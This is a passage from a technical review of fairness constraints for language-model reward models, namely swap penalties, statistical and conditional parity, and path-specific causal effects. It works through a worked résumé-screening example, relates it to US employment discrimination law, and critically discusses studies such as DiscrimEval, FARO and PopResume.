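In the same example, both sets of answers average 4 under the woman's prompt and 5 under the man's. Both brackets are zero, so the objective does not change the policy.

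These formulas become simpler when the only possible answers are "advance" and "reject", which contain no group words to swap. Let the reward margin be $m$ under one prompt and $m'$ under the other, and let $p$ and $p'$ be the policy's probabilities of answering "advance". Reward Symmetrization trains both versions on the margin $(m+m')/2$. If an applicant's margin is 1.13, and would be 1.23 with a name from the other group, both become 1.18 and the direct effect disappears from the training signal. The penalty in Transformed Reward Expectation Matching becomes

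$$\tfrac12\,(p-p')^2\,\big(m^2+m'^2\big)$$

Unless both margins are zero, this is zero only when the two versions of the applicant are equally likely to advance. It therefore also pushes against bias that the policy had before this stage of training, whereas Reward Symmetrization leaves that bias in place.

### What training did to the gaps

One of the tests in this study was DiscrimEval, a swap test for decisions that Anthropic released with *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). In each of its 70 scenarios, most of them generated with a language model's help, the model being tested answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve a loan. The explicit version states the person's age, race and gender, and combining these across the scenarios gives 9,450 prompts. The name-based version signals race and gender through a name instead, as field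 experiments on employers do, and it produced smaller differences between groups.

Demir and colleagues used a subset with age fixed at 30 and four combinations of race and gender. For each prompt they computed the log odds of "yes", which is also the quantity that a reward margin shifts in the applicant's case. They subtracted one group's log odds from the other's in each scenario and averaged the differences over the 70 scenarios. Bias against women in one scenario can therefore cancel bias in their favour in another.

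Their starting policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, which they first trained on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no person. It treated the groups almost alike, but it was not very helpful. They then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO, both on its own and with each of the four objectives.

Ordinary GRPO made the answers more helpful and widened the differences between groups. It ended with the largest DiscrimEval gap of the five runs and the lowest accuracy on questions where the right answer treats both groups equally. Language model judges also gave its free-form answers the lowest marks for consistency of advice, assumed capability, tone and avoiding needless remarks about the group. The four constrained runs reached a similar reward on prompts that mentioned no person, so the constraints did little harm to general quality by that measure.

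Response Matching did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but its sample answers to an open-ended question still differed by race. When users asked how to reach a savings goal, the white user read that race had no bearing, and the Black user got a referral to Black-led banks and churches. After Reward Symmetrization, a man who asked about mortgages got a plain comparison. A woman who asked the same question read that women often prefer fixed rates and that career interruptions made these the safer choice. If a lender's chatbot gave her that answer, she could argue that the lender had steered her because of her sex.

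The judges gave Transformed Reward Expectation Matching the highest marks, and its remaining faults were mostly disclaimers and needless remarks. Every objective slowed the growth of the differences, but none restored the starting model's invariance, and Reward Expectation Matching ended with a DiscrimEval gap far larger than the starting model's. When the researchers mixed in dependent prompts and prompts about no one, the two objectives they tested ended with the same DiscrimEval gap as ordinary GRPO. Doubling the weight $\alpha$ on Transformed Reward Expectation Matching narrowed the gap but lowered the reward and the judges' marks.

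The finding that ordinary training widened the differences is fairly convincing, because it appeared on DiscrimEval, on the equal-treatment questions and in the judges' assessments. The ranking of the four objectives is less certain. The judges saw one answer at a time and had to imagine the other version, and their agreement beyond chance was only fair. The study also used one small policy and one reward model.

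### The applicant after a swap

Suppose the applicant's name is the only sign of race in her résumé, and the developer swaps names and reduces the penalty to zero. The reward model then loses the direct effect of 0.10, and the gap between the groups falls from 0.65 to 0.55. Of the remaining gap, 0.20 comes from experience, 0.30 from neighbourhood and 0.05 from age. Her disparate treatment claim is now weak, unless someone chose the neighbourhood term to exclude her group, but her disparate impact claim is almost as strong as before.

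This assumes that the other weights stay the same, but retraining may change them. If annotators favoured group 1, the loss still rewards the model for predicting their choices, and neighbourhood can provide some of the information that the name did. If the weight on neighbourhood rose from 0.60 to 0.70, the gap would be 0.60.

Evidence from real applications supports the same conclusion. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, using names and pronouns that signalled different races and genders. The language models they tested generally rated the versions with women's and minority names moderately higher. But deleting names and pronouns had little effect on the ratios between the groups' selection rates. Gaebler and colleagues warn that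 a model that is not given names would pass a swap test while group membership still influenced its ratings through the rest of the application.

The effect of a swap constraint on the gap depends on the model. *PopResume* (2026) estimated the effects of race on language models' scores for software developers' résumés. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the total effect was −0.767 and the direct effect only −0.064, too small to distinguish from zero. That model would already nearly satisfy a swap constraint, even though almost all of the effect of race would remain. For Llama 3.1 8B, a direct effect of 0.552 partly offset an indirect effect of −0.964, giving a total of −0.412. Removing only the direct effect would more than double the size of the total, so a constraint aimed at disparate treatment can make a disparate impact worse.

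### Widening the swap

The constraint's effect depends largely on which words the developer swaps. For race, Demir and colleagues' rule swaps "black" and "white" and leaves names unchanged. Few résumés state the applicant's race, so for most of them this rule would produce two identical texts and a penalty of zero, and the gap would stay at 0.65. The developer could insert a phrase such as "a Black applicant" during training, but a model that learns to ignore the phrase may not learn to ignore names. Rozado (2026) found that deleting an explicit gender field reduced a gender disparity in language models' choices of candidate but did not eliminate it, probably because the names still indicated gender.

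Swapping names as well would remove the 0.10, but names are not the only signal. *Beyond the Name* (2026) uses 620 versions of 20 Sydney résumés that differ only in the "Additional Information" section, where the clues to ethnicity range from explicit statements to subtle hints. A program can delete a name or a declared language by rule, but removing such clues from ordinary prose means rewriting it.

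A developer could also change the applicant's address. If the name and the address always change together, the penalty only requires their combined effect to be zero. The reward model could satisfy it by keeping the weight of 0.60 on neighbourhood and giving group a weight of −0.60, which would mark down every member of group 1 for their race. Changing one item at a time prevents this. If the penalty reaches zero and the other weights stay the same, the results are:

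| What the developer swaps, one item at a time | Gap that remains |
|---|---|
| The words "black" and "white", where the résumé contains neither | 0.65 |
| Name | 0.55 |
| Name and address | 0.25 |
| Name, address and experience | 0.05 |

Swapping the address removes a proxy for race, so the constraint begins to address disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. Swapping experience as well removes the total effect of race and makes the score counterfactually fair, but it also stops the reward model from using a qualification that the employer may be able to justify as a business necessity.

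To change experience realistically, the developer has to know how much of it the applicant would have had as a member of the other group. One option is to ask a language model. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) had a small language model rewrite medical and criminal records as they might have looked if the person's race had been different. About 32 per cent of the rewritten medical records and 23 per cent of the criminal ones violated causal relationships that the researchers had estimated from the data. These error rates are rough because the estimates assume that no unrecorded factor affects two variables at once.

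## Constraints that make rewards statistically independent of group

A swap penalty needs a rewritten copy of each résumé, but nobody can reliably write the résumé an applicant would have had as a member of another race. A developer can avoid the rewriting by comparing the scores of real résumés between racial groups. Statistical parity requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups. This makes scores statistically independent of group, so nobody could infer anything about an applicant's race from the score alone. Conditional parity requires the same distribution only among applicants who share the value of an allowed variable, such as years of experience.

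Researchers who train reward models mostly use parity as a proxy for counterfactual invariance, which they cannot observe. Parity also matters in its own right in law, because a disparate impact case starts from a gap between groups.

### What invariance implies about the data

The argument for using statistical independence as a stand-in for counterfactual invariance comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which studies text classifiers that react to details they should ignore. A score that is counterfactually invariant to race depends only on the parts of a text that race does not affect. If those parts are also unrelated to race in the data, the score is unrelated to race too, which anyone with the data can check.

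The form of independence depends on how the data arose. When annotators read a text and then label it, an invariant score must be independent of the attribute overall. When the label comes first, as when a customer who already likes a product writes a glowing review, the score only has to be independent of the attribute among texts with the same label. Fairness researchers call this weaker condition equalized odds. It can also apply to annotators' labels if the selection of the data depended on both the label and the attribute. Veitch and colleagues found that a penalty of the wrong form can make a model do worse on swap tests.

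In the applicant's case, a reward model that used only age would be counterfactually fair and still score the groups differently, even though preference data seem to call for overall independence. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a more general rule that invariance implies independence among people who match on variables that account for every non-causal link between the attribute and the score. Here that variable is age. A penalty that enforces overall parity would penalize the age-only model even though it is counterfactually fair.

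Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out when a group-level condition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. They treat three ways in which a dataset can come to link a group with a label:

| Source of the link | What it could look like in hiring | Equivalent condition |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Annotators mark down good applicants from one group | Statistical parity |
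| Selection on the label | Good performers and members of one group are likelier to appear in the records | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors | The records cover only people hired for their résumés and their group | Calibration: people with equal scores do equally well, whatever their group |

Annotator prejudice is a form of measurement error, so parity appears to be the right constraint according to the table. Anthis and Veitch added this kind of error to the labels in census income data with a simulated protected attribute. Their counterfactually fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the distorted labels (77.0 against 82.8 per cent) but more accurate on the undistorted ones (82.0 against 80.3 per cent). A developer who measures accuracy by agreement with biased annotators may therefore mistake a gain in accuracy for a loss.

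However, these equivalences assume that the parts of a record that the attribute affects carry no information of their own about the label. Group affects experience, and experience may well predict job performance, which would violate that assumption. Parity is easiest to defend as a form of counterfactual fairness when no qualification both depends on group and predicts the label, but hiring usually involves such a qualification.

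### Why parity does not guarantee invariance

Parity is necessary for invariance under the right conditions, but it is never sufficient. If half of each group advances, it may be that no applicant's result depends on their group, or that every applicant would have had the opposite result as a member of the other group. The records would look the same in both cases. If only 30 per cent of each group advances, group could still decide the result for up to 60 per cent of applicants, half of them gaining from it and half losing.

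Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions puts any general limit on how often changing the attribute would change the outcome. In the extreme case above, every rejected applicant would have advanced but for her race. Under *Bostock*, the equal totals would not be a defense against her claim.

They also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a score is exactly invariant only if it ignores everything the attribute affects. For the applicant, the score could then use only age. A developer who wants the reward model to use experience has to give up exact counterfactual invariance to race, except in the rare case where several effects happen to cancel.

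### Matching the distributions of rewards

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition, and use it to steer training towards invariance. Their penalty is based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. With a function $k$ that gives the similarity of two rewards, it can be computed as

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(r_0,r_0')]+\mathbb{E}[k(r_1,r_1')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r_0,r_1)]$$

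where $r_0$ and $r_0'$ are rewards drawn at random from one group and $r_1$ and $r_1'$ from the other. The first two terms measure how similar rewards are within each group, and the last measures how similar they are across groups. With a suitable $k$, such as a Gaussian curve, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This is stricter than comparing averages. If one group's rewards are all 1 and the other's are half 0 and half 2, the averages match but the MMD is positive.

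The training data came from Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Wang and colleagues kept the 35,567 samples that contained a word from their lists of demographic terms and sorted them into 60 bins, one for each combination of four age categories, three genders and five races. They then added the MMD between every pair of bins to the Bradley-Terry loss:

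$$L_{\text{pref}}(r)+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. In the unconditional version, each bin contains chosen and rejected answers together. In the conditional version, the penalty compares chosen answers with chosen answers and rejected with rejected, which resembles equalized odds. This is not conditional parity in the sense a lawyer would need, because the variable held fixed is the annotator's verdict and not a qualification such as experience.

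The bins sort texts by the words they contain, whether or not those words describe people. "Old" and "mature" count as age terms and "native" as a racial one, so a question about an old car or a native plant could end up in a demographic bin. Texts in different bins can also differ in subject. If prompts that mention one race are more often attempts to provoke an insult, the answers to them may deserve lower rewards on average, and the penalty would still push the reward distributions together. A swap penalty avoids this problem because it compares each text with a copy in which the group term has been swapped.

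#### Equal rewards and unequal decisions

This design has a more basic weakness when the decisions are about people. Suppose annotators choose "advance" for every applicant in group 1 and "reject" for every applicant in group 0, and the reward model learns to give each chosen answer a reward of 2 and each rejected answer a reward of 0. Half the rewards in each group are then 2 and half are 0, so the unconditional penalty is zero. The conditional penalty is also zero, because chosen answers get the same reward in both groups, and so do rejected answers. A policy trained on these rewards would still learn to advance only members of group 1.

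The penalty misses this because it pools rewards for opposite decisions. To equalise outcomes, a developer would have to compare the groups' rewards for the same decision or, better, the margin by which each group's reward for "advance" exceeds its reward for "reject". Adding a constant to every score under one group's prompts would not change that margin, so the reward model could not meet the constraint that way.

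#### A parity penalty judged by a swap test

Wang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B against each reward model and tested it on DiscrimEval. The scores below are estimates of how strongly each attribute affected the decision, so lower is better. The name-based prompts still state the person's age.

| | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
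| Gender, stated | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Race, stated | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Age, in the same prompts | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Gender, from the name | 0.181 | 0.264 | 0.070 |
| Race, from the name | 0.230 | 0.181 | 0.213 |
| Age, in the name-based prompts | 0.261 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Reported average | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.058 |

Both penalties lowered the average, and the unconditional one halved it. (The six figures for the conditional penalty average 0.089, not the reported 0.084.) But both penalties increased the effect of age in the explicit prompts, and the conditional penalty increased the effect of gendered names by almost half. About 60 per cent of the unconditional penalty's improvement came from age in the name-based prompts, and Title VII does not cover age. The effect of racial names, which matters most for a résumé, fell only from 0.230 to 0.213, and without margins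 of error, a change that small is weak evidence of a real reduction.

DiscrimEval is a swap test, which measures what happens when one text changes, whereas the penalty equalises rewards across texts on different subjects. The improvement is encouraging, but the penalty does not mathematically guarantee it. The improvement also does not show whether the model would select similar shares of two groups from a real pool of applicants, whose experience and addresses differ along with their names.

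The form of the penalty also seems to matter for other biases. In a test of flattery, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right" in front of most of the preferred answers in the training data. After ordinary training, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 93 per cent of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 63 per cent and the conditional penalty to 20 per cent, whereas on DiscrimEval the unconditional penalty did better.

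Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, compared the method of Wang and colleagues with their own, which extracts the features of a text that are independent of the unwanted attribute and trains the reward model only on those. When they varied how strongly flattery correlated with correct answers, worst-case accuracy was 0.54 for Wang and colleagues' method, 0.63 for their own and 0.47 for an ordinary reward model. They did not test discrimination. Applied to race, their approach would discard much of a résumé's information about experience, since experience is not independent of race in the applicant's case.

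### Equal agreement with annotators

Choi and colleagues avoid raw rewards. Their method, called FARO, works with $p$, the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's own choice. They define three constraints on the average of $p$, and use one at a time:

- Demographic parity requires the average to be about equal in every group.
- Equalized odds requires this separately for the pairs that the model ranks as the annotator did and for those that it ranks the other way. The standard definition would separate cases by their true label instead.
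- "Counterfactual fairness" requires the average to be about equal among members of different groups who share the value of an unrestricted attribute $U$, such as education.

For two groups $i$ and $j$ and a value $k$ of the unrestricted attribute, the last of these is

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[p\mid S=i,\,U=k]-\mathbb{E}[p\mid S=j,\,U=k]\,\big|\le\mu$$

where $S$ is the protected attribute and $\mu$ is the tolerance. Nothing in this formula changes anyone's group. It compares different people who have the same education, which makes it a form of conditional parity. Anthis and Veitch show that conditional parity is equivalent to counterfactual fairness only if holding the allowed variable fixed breaks every link between the group and the parts of the record that the group does not affect. Education would not do that for age.

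#### What the constraint equalises

All three constraints apply to how well the reward model agrees with annotators, not to who receives the favourable answer. Suppose annotators would advance 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and the reward model gives the annotators' choice a probability of 0.9 in every case. The average of $p$ is 0.9 for both groups, so FARO's demographic parity holds exactly. If each candidate receives the higher-scoring answer, the model advances 50 men and 30 women, and the ratio of the selection rates is 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold.

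Correcting the disparity would violate the constraint. If the reward model instead favoured advancing 20 of the women whom the annotators had turned down, it would disagree with the annotators about those 20. With a probability of 0.1 for the annotators' choice in these cases, the average of $p$ for women would be

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$$

compared with 0.9 for men. The selection rates would now be equal, but FARO would register a disparity of 0.16 and push the model back towards the annotators, unless it could close the difference by agreeing less about men.

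FARO's demographic parity therefore does not correspond to the first stage of a disparate impact case. It is closer to a requirement that a test be equally accurate for each group. Equal accuracy could matter to a business-necessity defence if the test predicted job performance, but the reward model predicts annotators' choices.

The group can also be the one an annotator belongs to. Choi and colleagues trained on PRISM, a dataset that records the demographics of people who chatted with language models and rated the answers. On this data, the constraint makes the reward model reflect different groups' preferences about equally well. This is a reasonable aim for a chatbot with users worldwide, but employment law does not require it.

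#### How the training works

FARO gives each constraint a weight, stored in a list $\lambda$, and all the weights start at zero. The algorithm trains the reward model on the preference loss plus the weighted constraint violations. It then measures how far each group is from a reference group, raises the weight of any constraint whose violation exceeds its tolerance, and retrains with the new weights. After the last round, it averages the parameters from all the rounds.

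Comparing every group with one reference group requires fewer constraints than comparing every pair. Nine groups, such as three genders combined with three employment statuses, need eight comparisons instead of 36. However, the guarantee is looser, because two groups that are each within 0.05 of the reference group can still be 0.10 apart.

Choi and colleagues prove that the remaining violation shrinks with more rounds and more data. The part due to limited data is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving it requires four times as many examples from that group. The proof relies on convexity when it averages the parameters, but neural networks are not convex in their parameters. The result therefore gives reason to expect the method to work but doesn't guarantee that it will for a particular reward model.

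Another of their theorems extends the guarantee from the reward model to the policy: training against the fair reward model yields a policy at least as fair as training against an ordinary one, apart from a small error. The proof relies on the claim that smaller group differences in the reward must produce smaller differences in the policy, which overlooks bias in the reference model. Suppose the reference model favours group 1 by 0.65 in log odds and the ordinary reward model favours group 0 by the same amount. With $\beta=1$ these biases cancel, and the trained policy treats the groups alike. A reward model that treats the groups equally would leave the whole 0.65 in place. The theorem can therefore fail when the ordinary reward model and the reference model are biased in opposite directions.

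#### What the experiments found

The main test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. The reward model's answer to each question was the option it scored highest. The ambiguous questions do not give enough information to choose between two people, so the correct answer is that one cannot tell. A bias score further from zero means that wrong answers lean more consistently towards or against the stereotype.

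| Bias on ambiguous questions | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Conditional parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy on these questions changed little for Gemma and Qwen and rose for Phi. But the comparison is with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on the same PRISM data without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data.

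In a second test, the reward model picked one of ten sampled answers to prompts that mentioned a wide range of identities. Using the constrained reward models to pick answers greatly lowered toxicity for Gemma but only slightly for the other two models. Neither test trained a policy by reinforcement learning, so these results do not test the claim that fairness carries over from reward to policy. They also do not measure selection rates.

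### Penalising mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero exactly when the two are independent. A penalty on the mutual information between reward and group therefore aims at the same condition as MMD. *GUARD* enforces it with an adversary, a second model trained to predict a text's category from its reward, while the reward model is trained to make that prediction fail. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses a similar penalty against general biases in reward models.

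Not all of *GUARD*'s categories are protected groups. One experiment uses 19 categories of harm, and discrimination law has no counterpart to making rewards independent of those. A companion paper, *Idea*, presents such constraints as a way to make reward models more reliable. Both papers report nearly neutral results on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ mainly in the group they mention. As with DiscrimEval, using this benchmark means evaluating a parity penalty with something close to a swap test.

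### The applicant under statistical parity

In the applicant example, suppose a developer penalises the right quantity, which is the difference between the groups' average margins for "advance" over "reject". That difference starts at 0.65, with 0.10 from group, 0.20 from experience, 0.30 from neighbourhood and 0.05 from age. The penalty does not determine which weights will change.

If the reward model can tell which group an applicant belongs to, it can change the weight on group from 0.10 to −0.55:

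$$-0.55+0.20+0.30+0.05=0$$

The averages now match, but a member of group 1 scores 0.55 lower than a member of group 0 with an identical record. The direct effect of race has grown from 0.10 to 0.55 and changed direction, so a constraint intended to remove disparate impact has created disparate treatment.

Training may well lead to this solution, because it preserves the ranking of applicants within each group and so tends to reduce accuracy less than distorting the other weights would. Leaving race out of the input may not prevent it, since a résumé contains a name. A parity penalty can even train the reward model to infer race from names, because doing so helps close the gap.

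Suppose instead that the résumés contain no direct sign of race, so that the weight on group is zero. The reward model can still reach parity by changing the weight on neighbourhood from 0.60 to −0.50:

$$0.20+(-0.50\times0.5)+0.05=0$$

The constrained reward now gives people a lower score for living in the favoured part of town, although nobody has shown that living there makes them worse at the job. Among members of group 0 with the same experience and age, the 30 per cent who live there score half a point below the rest. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes this problem in methods that use group labels during training but produce a model that does not take group as an input. When other features correlate with group, such a model treats groups differently through those features and also discriminates among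 members of the same group.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives an example from computer science. A model of this kind can reach parity between men and women by favouring subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over subfields with more men, such as machine learning. A woman who specialises in machine learning is then disadvantaged by a correction meant to help women.

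#### Parity belongs to a particular pool

These solutions balance the groups only in the data the developer used. Suppose another employer attracts applicants whose experience does not differ by group, but whose addresses and ages still do. The 0.20 from experience disappears, and either corrected model now puts group 1 behind by 0.20. A disparate impact case concerns the pool for one job, so parity in a general training set is weak evidence about any one employer. A swap constraint generalises better in this respect because it applies to each résumé separately.

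Groups with equal average margins may also have unequal selection rates. Suppose every member of group 1 has a margin of 1, while half of group 0 has a margin of 0 and half has a margin of 2. An employer who advances everyone above 1.5 takes half of group 0 and nobody from group 1. Matching the whole distribution of margins, for instance with MMD, makes selection rates equal at every cutoff.

Statistical parity in the distribution of margins for the favourable decision, measured among a job's actual applicants, best matches the first stage of a disparate impact case. If this constraint holds and the reference model treats the groups alike, their selection rates should be about equal, and the plaintiff has no overall disparity to prove. Even then, a plaintiff could rely on *Connecticut v. Teal* to challenge one part of the process. In the version without a weight on group, the new neighbourhood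 term alone puts group 1 behind by 0.25.

### The applicant under conditional parity

Statistical parity also removes the 0.20 that comes from experience, which the employer might have justified as a business necessity. Conditional parity given experience allows for this by comparing only applicants with equal experience. Assume that, within each group, neighbourhood and age do not vary with experience. The difference between the groups at any level of experience is then

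$$0.10+0.30+0.05=0.45$$

Bringing this to zero leaves an overall gap of 0.20, the same amount that the earlier causal analysis attributed to business necessity. The weights can again change in different ways:

| Constraint | Weight on group | Weight on neighbourhood | Gap at equal experience | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Statistical parity, group visible | −0.55 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 |
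| Statistical parity, group hidden | 0 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Conditional parity, group visible | −0.35 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Conditional parity, group hidden | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |

When group is visible, conditional parity still produces disparate treatment, because the model deducts 0.35 from members of group 1 to offset their better addresses and higher age. When group is hidden, the model cancels the effect of age with a small penalty on the favoured neighbourhood. This distorts the weights much less than statistical parity does, and members of the two groups with equal experience score the same on average.

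Conditional parity therefore allows for a business necessity defence, but it does not test whether the defence would succeed. The developer chooses experience as the allowed variable, and could have chosen neighbourhood instead. The constraint also does not limit how much experience counts. If the reward model tripled the weight on experience to 0.30 a year, the overall gap would rise from 0.20 to 0.60 and the penalty would still be zero.

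## Constraints that remove some causal paths and keep others

Conditional parity lets a reward model use experience, but the model can satisfy it by lowering one race's scores to offset that group's better addresses. A path-specific constraint instead removes the effect of race along the causal paths that the developer has marked as unacceptable, and allows disparities that arise through other paths. Unlike a name swap or statistical parity, this constraint has a natural place for business necessity.

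### From fair prediction to a penalty on rewards

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, defined discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute on an outcome along certain causal pathways. Their method fits a model to the data as closely as possible while keeping that effect within bounds:

$$\epsilon_l \le \Delta^{\rho} \le \epsilon_u$$

Here $\rho$ is the set of unacceptable paths and $\Delta^{\rho}$ is the effect along them. According to *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), the bounds that matter in practice are zero or nearly zero, and context and ethics determine which paths are unfair. A model fitted this way describes a world without the unfair effect, but real applicants come from a world that has it. Nabi and Shpitser therefore proposed converting each new person's record to its fair-world equivalent before making a prediction.

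Silvia Chiappa, in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), gives a recursive rule for computing the effect along chosen paths. It starts at the outcome and works backwards. Along the chosen paths, each variable takes the value it would have if the attribute changed, and along all others it keeps its original value. Suppose that living in the favoured neighbourhood also helps people gain experience. The effect of race that reaches the margin through experience, without passing through neighbourhood, is then

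$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{x_0,\,N_{x_0},\,E_{x_1,N_{x_0}}}\big]-\mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}]$$

The applicant gets the experience that a member of group 1 would have gained while living at her old address. This quantity cannot always be estimated from data. Chiappa shows a diagram in which the effect of a path cannot be determined if one variable is not recorded.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) applies the idea to decisions about people with given characteristics, starting from each person's actual group. If the developer marks every path as unacceptable, the condition can become equivalent to counterfactual fairness. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the idea to policies trained by reinforcement learning, though not to language models. In its example, a bank may not respond to a borrower's race but may respond to income, even if the borrower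 earns less because an employer once discriminated. The bank has no duty under this specification to correct for the employer's discrimination. American law can be stricter, since Duke Power had to justify its diploma rule even though it had not caused the gap in schooling.

For the applicant, a developer who allows experience but not neighbourhood could train the reward model on

$$L_{\text{pref}}(r)+\lambda\big(\Delta_G^2+\Delta_N^2\big)$$

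where $\Delta_G$ is the direct effect of group on the margin for "advance" and $\Delta_N$ is the effect through neighbourhood. These start at 0.10 and 0.30. If both reach zero and the other weights stay the same, the gap between the groups falls from 0.65 to 0.25. Experience accounts for 0.20 of what remains. The other 0.05 comes from age, which group does not cause, so no path from group to the margin carries it.

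The developer has to penalise the two effects separately. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) defines the unfair effect as a single quantity for all the unfair paths together, which here would be $\Delta_G+\Delta_N$. A reward model could bring that sum to zero by changing the weight on group to −0.30 so that the two effects cancel, much as it could offset the effects of a name and an address that always change together.

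Swapping the name and the address one at a time also leaves a gap of 0.25. Swapping differs from a path-specific constraint if neighbourhood affects experience. Swapping the address does not change the applicant's years of experience, but a path-specific constraint can also remove the part of her experience that her address explains.

### How much an allowed path may carry

Like conditional parity, a constraint that only sets the unacceptable effects to zero places no limit on how much experience counts.

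*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* criticises earlier path-specific work for leaving allowed paths unrestricted. It proposes that an allowed path should carry the same effect in the prediction as in the real outcome:

$$\mathcal{C}_i(X,\hat Y)=\mathcal{C}_i(X,Y)$$

where $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the effect along path $i$, $\hat Y$ is the prediction and $Y$ is what actually happens. For the employer whose records support a weight of only 0.04 for each year of experience, this sets the effect at 0.08, in line with Kim and Eisler's view that the weight needs justifying too.

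Whether meeting the condition supports a business-necessity defence then depends on which outcome is used as $Y$. A reward model learns to predict annotators' choices, so a developer would naturally use those choices as $Y$. But *Mind the Gap* proves that, under the assumptions of the standard fairness model, a score that predicts an outcome as well as possible reproduces the protected attribute's effects on that outcome along every path. An accurate reward model would therefore meet the condition on its allowed paths even if annotators greatly overrate experience. To support the defence, $Y$ would have to be job performance, which preference data do not record.

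Even a score that meets this condition can lead to decisions that widen the gap. In an example from *Mind the Gap*, a company has hired 49 per cent of its female applicants and 51 per cent of its male ones. A model whose only input is an applicant's sex gives women a score of 0.49 and men 0.51. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires every man and no women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

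This is the reason for distinguishing weak from strong business necessity. Both require the score to carry the real-world effect along an allowed path. Weak business necessity forbids the decision rule from adding anything to that effect, while the strong version places no limit on what the rule adds.

A language model can amplify differences in the same way. A model that advances 49 per cent of one group and 51 per cent of another when it samples its answers could advance none of the first group and all of the second if it always gave the most likely answer. Reinforcement learning can also widen a difference, because the optimal policy divides the reward margin by $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the 0.20 from experience multiplies the odds of advancing by 1.22. With $\beta=0.1$, it multiplies them by 7.4. A path-specific constraint on the reward does not limit this effect.

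Title VII does not distinguish between weak and strong business necessity. But the weak form seems closer to the statute, because a plaintiff could challenge a cutoff as an employment practice in its own right. An employer who had proved only that experience matters would then have to explain why it needed a cutoff that turned a small difference into a large one.

### Path-specific effects in résumé screening

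*PopResume* measures path-specific effects in language models that score résumés. Its 60,884 synthetic résumés cover five occupations, from registered nurses to construction labourers. The researchers took sex, race, age, education and state of residence from a US census survey, estimated experience from a long-running household survey, and drew names from government records. They then used fixed rules to turn each record into a résumé. The résumés therefore preserve real differences between groups in schooling and experience, which most swap tests do not.

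The researchers divided the mediators into job-relevant ones (education and experience) and proxies (name and address). Since either set might influence the other, they calculated each effect in both orders and averaged the results.

To do this, the researchers needed the average score in imaginary populations, such as men with the qualifications men would have but women's names and addresses. Their estimator combines a method that predicts scores from the records with one that reweights real records until they resemble the imaginary population. Errors in one method matter less when the other is accurate, and the estimate is correct if either method is right at each stage. They fitted both methods on four fifths of the data, applied them to the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth.

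Each model scored résumés from 0 to 100. The study had 120 cases, one for each combination of five occupations, two attributes, four models and three formats (text, an image of the résumé, and an image with a photograph).

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé does not state the group | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that largely cancel | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through job-relevant variables only | 6 of 120 |
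| An effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both job-relevant variables and proxies | 53 of 120 |

With 95 per cent confidence intervals, chance alone would produce about four apparent direct effects in 80 cases, so 49 is far too many to dismiss. But most of the effects are small. For software developers, the average differences in points out of 100 include:

| Model and comparison | Total | Direct | Through proxies | Through job-relevant variables |
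|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, men minus women | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | 1.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, white minus non-white | −0.77 | −0.06 | −0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, white minus non-white | −0.41 | 0.55 | −0.26 | −0.70 |

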